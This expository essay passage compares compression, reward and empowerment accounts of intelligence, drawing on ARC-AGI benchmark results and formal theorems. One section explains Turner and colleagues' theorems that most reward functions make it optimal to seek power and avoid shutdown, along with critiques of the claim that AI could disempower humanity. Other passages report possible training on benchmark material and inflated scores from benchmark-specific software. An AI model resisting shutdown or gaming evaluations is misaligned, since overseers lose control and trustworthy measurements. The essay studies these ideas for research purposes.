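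CompressARC's programs are also not short in Solomonoff's sense. Liao and Gu treat the length of the network's weights as fixed, although the weights themselves differ from puzzle to puzzle. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while four pairs of the largest grids take about 24,000 bits to write out cell by cell. CompressARC therefore minimises the extra information that its network needs, and the whole program can be longer than the puzzle.

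A second system, AlexNot, gives compression some independent support. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts. Using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, it solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original benchmark. CompressARC scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Another version of AlexNot rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from short, noisy records, so the approach is not limited to pictures.

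In all these cases, however, a short rule existed. People wrote each ARC puzzle around a rule that other people could spot from a few examples, and the equations were already known. CompressARC and AlexNot show that compression can find such a rule with very little data if the designer supplies a suitable vocabulary. They are weaker evidence that intelligence consists of compression, especially as a brute-force search through hand-written rules, which involved no learning, scored twice as high as CompressARC.

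### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles usually combine several rules and take people an average of about five minutes, but at least two members of the public solved each one. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with extra software that made it check and refine its answers, according to Chollet and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, an ARC Prize figure that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

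Smaller systems improved too. In the foundation's annual contest, where entries must run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the team's system uses open-source AI.

These gains did not come from pretraining alone. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even recent models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answer without reasoning first. This fits Kaplan's argument that pretraining loss does not measure much of what later training adds, since reinforcement learning made long reasoning effective.

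But the same training may have improved skill at ARC in particular. While testing Gemini 3, the foundation gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data included plenty of ARC material, though they cannot tell whether the developer intended this or how much it helped. Even without the secret test puzzles, a developer could have a model invent millions of similar ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The test would then contain few surprises for the model, and its difficulty in Chollet's sense would be low.

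### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

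The designers used program length to check that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. So although Chollet rejects compression as a definition of intelligence, the foundation uses it to measure novelty.

The score is based on the number of actions a first-time human player needs, divided by the number the model takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the launch version squares this ratio. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level instead of 10%. People solved every game, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the leading models at launch, scored 0.37%. Such low scores partly reflect the squaring, so 0.37% is not the share of levels the model won. *The ARC of Progress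 towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system based on reinforcement learning did better in an earlier preview, leading with 12.58%.

OpenAI's best score then rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol three months later (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). The newest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines them with earlier results and gives scores on two set-ups.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
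|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

In the standard set-up, a model can keep only the notes it writes between one move and the next. The adapted set-up also preserves its reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's higher score to this surrounding software. That seems too strong, because the software contains no knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot every unwritten thought after each move would also play badly.

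Chollet draws a similar line in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer but excludes software built for the benchmark. Scores obtained with such software can be very misleading. With one hand-built program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. It therefore built a short world model, as the compression account would predict, but it also had to work out what to aim for.

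### Counting the training and the computing power

These scores show that the best models can learn an unfamiliar game in very few moves. They do not measure learning efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because they exclude everything that happened before the game began. They also exclude computation between moves, so by this standard Stockfish is as efficient as AlphaZero whenever the two need the same number of moves to win, no matter how many more positions Stockfish examines.

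Cost data fill part of this gap. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort was cheaper overall because the model did more reasoning per move but finished in fewer moves. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

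Chollet's own formula does not count computing power either, though he suggests that other versions could. It counts only the training data that is relevant to the task, so a model trained on a billion pages about law and cookery gets almost no penalty for them when it plays a game with coloured blocks. This is partly fair, since the people in the comparison also had years of experience that nobody counted.

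Practice on similar games would matter much more. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder compares this with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, although it cannot show what data Anthropic used.

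Without that information, nobody can say whether CompressARC or a leading model is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Suppose all puzzles have equal value and each solved puzzle counts as full skill. If CompressARC solves 20% of them and its average ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.5, it scores 0.10. If the leading model solves 95% but has a ratio of only 0.1, because it was trained on many similar puzzles, it scores 0.095. With a ratio of 0.2, it would score 0.19. These ratios are invented. Working out the real ones would require at least a record of the ARC-like material in each model's training and some way to estimate how much knowledge Liao and Gu built into their network.

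## Where the three accounts coincide and where they choose differently

A good player of an ARC-AGI-3 game finds a short description of the rules and also wins, so the games cannot separate the compression account from the reward account. A simpler choice can. Suppose an agent may enter one of four rooms and knows what each contains:

- Room A shows a pattern of 1,000 bits that a 100-bit program generates. The agent does not know the program yet but is able to find it.
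- Room B pays a reward of 1. The other rooms pay nothing.
- Room C has four doors leading to four different places, and the agent can choose among them.
- Room D drops the agent at random in one of 16 places, whatever it does.

| What the agent maximises | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved by better compression | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
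| Path entropy, in bits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | D |

Compression alone does not select a room, because a compressor's task begins only once it has data. A designer has to add a rule for choosing one. If the rule is to save as many bits as possible, the compressor picks A. It avoids A if the rule is to minimise the compressed length of future data, because even the best description of A's pattern takes 100 bits.

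Empowerment and path entropy give D different values because only path entropy counts outcomes that the agent cannot control. The 2 bits for C assume that the agent picks each door equally often. If D offers only one action, the maximum occupancy principle favours C when it counts only the entropy of actions, and D when the entropy of the next state has more than half as much weight as that of actions.

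### Option value from uncertain rewards

Suppose that every final place has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and that the agent learns these rewards after entering a room but before choosing a door. Rooms A and B each contain one final place, worth 0.5 on average. In C the agent can take the best of four rewards, which averages 0.8, since the best of n such rewards averages n/(n+1). Room D is worth only 0.5 because the agent lands on one of its 16 places at random. If the agent could choose among them, D would be worth about 0.94.

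An agent that cares only about reward therefore picks C, as an empowerment maximiser would. C's options are valuable because the agent does not yet know what it will want to do with them, while D's randomness adds no reward.

This agreement depends on the details of the example. If the agent had to choose a door before learning the rewards, C would be worth 0.5 like the other rooms. If two of the four places differed only in their wallpaper and always had the same reward, C would be worth 0.75, but its empowerment would still be 2 bits. If B were known to give a reward of 0.9, the reward maximiser would go there. Inside C, the reward maximiser goes through the best door, but an empowerment maximiser would stay where it was if it were allowed to wait, because the places beyond the doors offer no further choices.

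### Compression progress as a reward

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on agents that choose their own data. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has sensed and done, while a compressor keeps looking for shorter descriptions of this history. Whenever the compressor finds one, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learner then chooses actions that should bring more rewards.

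In room A, the compressor might first find a repeated motif that cuts the description from 1,000 bits to 600, and later find the program that cuts it to 100. The agent would receive a reward of 400 for the first discovery and 500 for the second. After that it would get no more reward from the pattern, since there would be nothing left to learn from it.

An agent rewarded for compression progress rather than for short descriptions has a reason to stop sitting in the dark or watching white noise. A history of darkness already takes almost no bits to describe, and no program can shorten a history of white noise, so the agent can't make progress in either case. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which stay high when an agent watches noise. A 1991 version rewarded improvements in prediction instead.

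What counts as noise depends on the learner. Room A is worth 900 bits only to an agent that can find the program efficiently, because trying every 100-bit program would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

This design connects two of the accounts by making compression a special case of reward, but it derives neither from the other and leaves open how much curiosity should count. If 1,000 saved bits count as much as one unit of ordinary reward, room A is worth 0.9 and the agent prefers B, but if 500 bits count as one unit, A is worth 1.8 and the agent prefers A. This ratio cannot be derived from the theory of compression, so the designer has to choose it. The designer must also subtract reward when the compressor gets worse, or an agent could gain reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same pattern.

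*Driven by Compression Progress* accepts that a universal agent would discover curiosity for itself wherever it helped to earn external reward. It still argues for building curiosity in, because real agents have limited computing time and external rewards may be rare. This argument assumes that explaining the past better will help with later tasks, and the paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may harm the agent. The paper also proposes testing its account directly by asking people how rewarding they find a sequence while they learn to predict it. Their interest should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish once the predictions are perfect.

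### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The result for room C is a simple case of a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a state's power as the best return an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. The definition excludes the state's own reward and rescales the rest. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 0.5, and a state with a free choice of four final places has a power of 0.8.

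These numbers depend on how someone draws the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to places. For example, there are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the single place in room A and the four places in room C. The highest reward is in C in 96 of them and in A in the other 24.

The proof pairs each assignment that makes A better than C with one that makes C better than A, by swapping A's reward with the one behind a particular door in C. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour C as favour A. The same argument works in more complicated environments if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another.

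Few environments have such exact symmetry at every step. A weaker condition is enough for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because the only states that matter are those where it could end up. Shutdown is one such state, and most environments have many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, it would be optimal under most reward functions to stay away from the ghosts, although few of these functions resemble the game's actual score. An agent that cares only about the next reward has no such tendency, since later options don't count towards its goal.

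Optimal agents do not always seek power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a northern route leads to a state with access to three final places, and a north-eastern route to a state with access to only two of them. The northern state has more power, 0.75 against 0.67. But two-thirds of the time, the best place is one of the two on the north-eastern route, and going north would then be a detour.

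Power in this sense also differs from empowerment. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, each with a starter and a dessert, and another lets diners combine either starter with either dessert. Both restaurants have two possible desserts after two steps, so empowerment over the final state is 1 bit in each. But if a diner's enjoyment of each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, the better set menu gives an average total enjoyment of 1.23, and the best free combination gives 1.33. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could be fixed by measuring influence over whole trajectories, but they consider average return a more natural choice for an agent with rewards.

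Measuring power by average optimal return implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy would have you buy the winning ticket. This is a strange conclusion, so Turner and colleagues offer a second measure, based on the best policies an agent actually knows. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings stay the same.

### How far the power theorems reach

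The original theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes, and real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and proves similar results for many decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any procedure based on the expected utility of outcomes.

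More basically, counting reward assignments equally does not show how likely each one is. An engineer who wants a robot to switch itself off after cleaning will choose one of the uncommon reward functions that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

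In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems do not establish a strong enough tendency to support the claim that powerful AI systems would disempower humanity. Choosing a room with four doors is very different from taking control away from other people, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when the power-seeking policies they study would disempower others.

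*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a general version of the idea but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the rooms example, a room with doors to every place in the world would be at least as good as any other for every possible goal. Room C leads to only four places, so it is better for most goals but not all.

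The theorems therefore show only that, for most reward functions, maximising reward tends to involve keeping options open. An agent that keeps its options open need not obtain any reward. A reward maximiser keeps options open as a means, and gives them up once it has determined what to pursue. Hibbard (2014) draws a related distinction in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which lists "Maximizing Future Choice" among unintended instrumental actions that he refuses to call drives or goals.

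### World models in capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also connects reward with prediction. It proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. This limits a 1991 argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model.

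Their agent receives a goal, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault", and chooses actions based on the goal and the history so far. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes, whose rules do not change and in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent is competent: for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues then show how to calculate the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For an event with probability P, the error is at most

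√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 1/2, n is 101 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.10, but longer goals can reduce it. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if it achieves very long goals at a substantial fraction of the best possible rate.

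In this method, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with an unknown probability. Someone asks the agent to press a red button if it will aim for more than 50 lights or a blue button if it will aim for 50 or fewer, and then to pull the lever 100 times. A competent agent presses the button for the goal more likely to succeed. Repeating the question with other thresholds shows where the agent switches from red to blue. If it switches at around 70, the probability of a light is about 70%.

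The argument does not work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If such an agent prefers one lever to another, we can infer which is more likely to work, but both might work nearly always or hardly ever. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not contain any information that would let us bound the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem would predict as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not rely on unrealistically consistent agents, although the world was tiny.

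An accurate model can also be used for compression. With an error of 0.07, encoding an event that really has a probability of 1/2 takes at most about 1.015 bits instead of 1. In this sense, an agent that is good at many goals must be able to compress what happens in the world. But the theorem does not limit the length of the model, which could be a vast table of probabilities. The theorem therefore connects reward with accurate prediction, but not with the short programs that the compression account requires.

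The converse does not hold, because someone with a perfect model of the four rooms still has no reason to enter one of them until there is a goal. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. An observer can extract the information from its policy, but the agent might never use it in that form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one implicitly. Someone who reserves the term for an internal simulator could accept the theorem and still agree with Brooks about how the agent works.

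The model can also omit causes and rare events. When P is small, the limit on the error is large compared with P, so an agent may be competent without knowing whether something happens once in a thousand times or once in ten thousand. If rain and a wet pavement always appear in the same time step, an agent may achieve its goals without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point to an earlier result that adapting to changed environments does require this causal knowledge. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the main result to worlds that the agent only partly observes.

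### An empowerment term in Self-AIXI

Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi claim a closer connection between reward and options in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They start with Self-AIXI, the universal agent that predicts its own actions, and add a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of itself. Setting the penalty's weight to zero gives the original Self-AIXI.

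Researchers use variational empowerment to estimate empowerment when they cannot calculate it exactly. A decoder infers which actions the agent took from what happened. The more accurate the decoder, the closer the estimate comes to the true mutual information, which it can never exceed on average. The shortfall is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hayashi and Takahashi identify with Self-AIXI's penalty. As Self-AIXI learns to act optimally and to predict that it will do so, the penalty shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that it may seek power for its own sake as well as to obtain reward.

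The derivation supports a much weaker claim. Suppose the true mutual information in room C is 2 bits and a poor decoder gives an estimate of 1.2 bits. Improving the decoder raises the estimate to 2 bits, but the room still has four doors. Reducing the penalty makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent any more control.

The derivation also equates the decoder with the policy, although a decoder infers actions from their results and a policy chooses actions before the results exist. In many situations an optimal agent always takes the same best action, so its behaviour carries no information, however many other actions were available.

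The four rooms are a counterexample to the literal claim in the paper's title. If AIXI knows that only room B gives a reward, it enters B, where its empowerment is zero. The paper's actual result is a formal similarity between a penalty for poor self-prediction and the error in an empowerment estimate. An engineer could still add an empowerment bonus to Self-AIXI to encourage exploration, as recommended in the paper, but would be choosing that motive rather than deriving it from reward.

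Hayashi and Takahashi also rewrite AIXI's rule for choosing actions as minimising free energy, a quantity that comes from a more ambitious attempt to unify the accounts.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as systems that keep themselves within the range of states they expect to occupy. Active inference is a family of algorithms based on this principle. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden causes produce its observations, and uses related quantities to revise its beliefs and choose its actions.

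For beliefs, the quantity is variational free energy, which is a code length. It is the sum of how far the agent's beliefs have moved from their starting point, measured in bits, and the average number of bits needed to encode the observation under those beliefs. Suppose an agent sees the wet pavement from the earlier example, in which half of all days are rainy and the pavement is wet on three-quarters of rainy days and a quarter of dry ones. If the agent keeps the probability of rain at one half, its free energy is about 1.21 bits. Raising the probability to three-quarters, as Bayes' rule requires, reduces free energy to 1 bit. This is the lowest possible value, and it equals the code length for wet pavement, which occurs on half of all days. Perception in this theory is therefore a form of compression, closely related to minimum description length.

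The agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a fully observed world this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. A partly observed world adds a penalty for states that produce ambiguous observations. The preferences are a probability distribution, so an agent that likes warmth "expects" to be warm and acts to make that true.

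To compare this with reward, Da Costa and colleagues give each state a preferred probability that grows exponentially with its reward multiplied by a number β. Using powers of 2, minimising the divergence then amounts to maximising

β × expected reward + entropy of future states.

In the four rooms, B scores β and D scores 4. A plan to go through a particular door in C scores 0, because its result is certain. The agent therefore enters D if β is below 4 and B if β is above 4. The agent maximises reward only in the limit, as β grows without bound and the entropy term becomes negligible. Even then, if several plans bring equal reward, the agent prefers the one with the most entropy.

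Da Costa and colleagues describe this preference as leaving options open, which is misleading when the uncertainty comes from the world rather than from the agent's later choices. If all four rooms gave the same reward, this tie-breaking rule would pick D, where the agent chooses nothing, over C, where it has four doors to choose from. Maximising path entropy would also favour D over C, whereas maximising empowerment would favour C.

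The standard version of active inference is also guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead, because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a lift goes at random to one of two floors. A reward of 1 is behind the left door on one floor and the right door on the other, and staying outside gives 0.6. Taking the lift with a door already chosen succeeds only half the time, so the standard version stays outside. An agent that chooses a door after seeing which floor it has reached can get 1 every time. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, plans for these later decisions, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps in the same limit. Both proofs assume that the agent already knows how the world works.

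### One divergence for many objectives

Friston also co-wrote *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), which presents a broader framework covering most of the objectives in this comparison. It describes an agent by two probability distributions. The actual distribution covers what the agent senses, does and believes, and the target distribution describes what the agent would prefer all of these to be. The agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution to the target, and different choices of variables and targets produce familiar objectives.

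| What the agent adjusts | Target | What appears in the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about fixed data | A model that explains the data | Description length |
| Actions | Higher probability for higher reward | Expected reward and the entropy of actions |
| Actions | A model that infers actions from their results | Empowerment |
| Beliefs and actions | A model that explains the past and predicts the future | Description length and information gain |

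Information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its model, is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress. Hafner and colleagues argue that information gain belongs with description length, because an agent that learns by explaining its past observations should also seek future observations it can learn from. This gives the compression account a motive for choosing data, but the motive comes from applying the same divergence to actions, not from compression itself.

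The last column of the table lists individual terms of the divergence, and an agent that minimises the whole divergence may behave differently from one that maximises a single term, as the empowerment row shows. If the target has no preference among final places, the divergence falls as the entropy of the final place rises. That entropy is the sum of the information the agent's actions carry about the final place and the randomness they leave. Room C provides 2 bits, all from choice, and room D provides 4 bits, all from chance. Minimising the whole divergence therefore favours room D, although maximising empowerment favours room C.

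Ordinary reward maximisation is again a limiting case, in which the target is so sharply peaked that entropy hardly matters. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that the divergence over all variables is an upper bound on the divergence over observations alone. Reducing the bound is a reasonable way to bring observations closer to the preferred ones, but the two objectives can rank actions differently.

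The framework is useful for comparing objectives because designers have to state their targets, but it is too permissive as a theory of intelligence. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that without limits on the target it "can describe any system", since one can always choose the system's actual behaviour as its target. For example, an agent that always enters room A has zero divergence from a target in which it always enters A, and the same is true for B, C and D. Hafner and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that intelligent agents have especially expressive models as their targets. This could turn out to be false, but their paper contains no experiments, and testing it would require a way to identify an agent's target other than from its behaviour.
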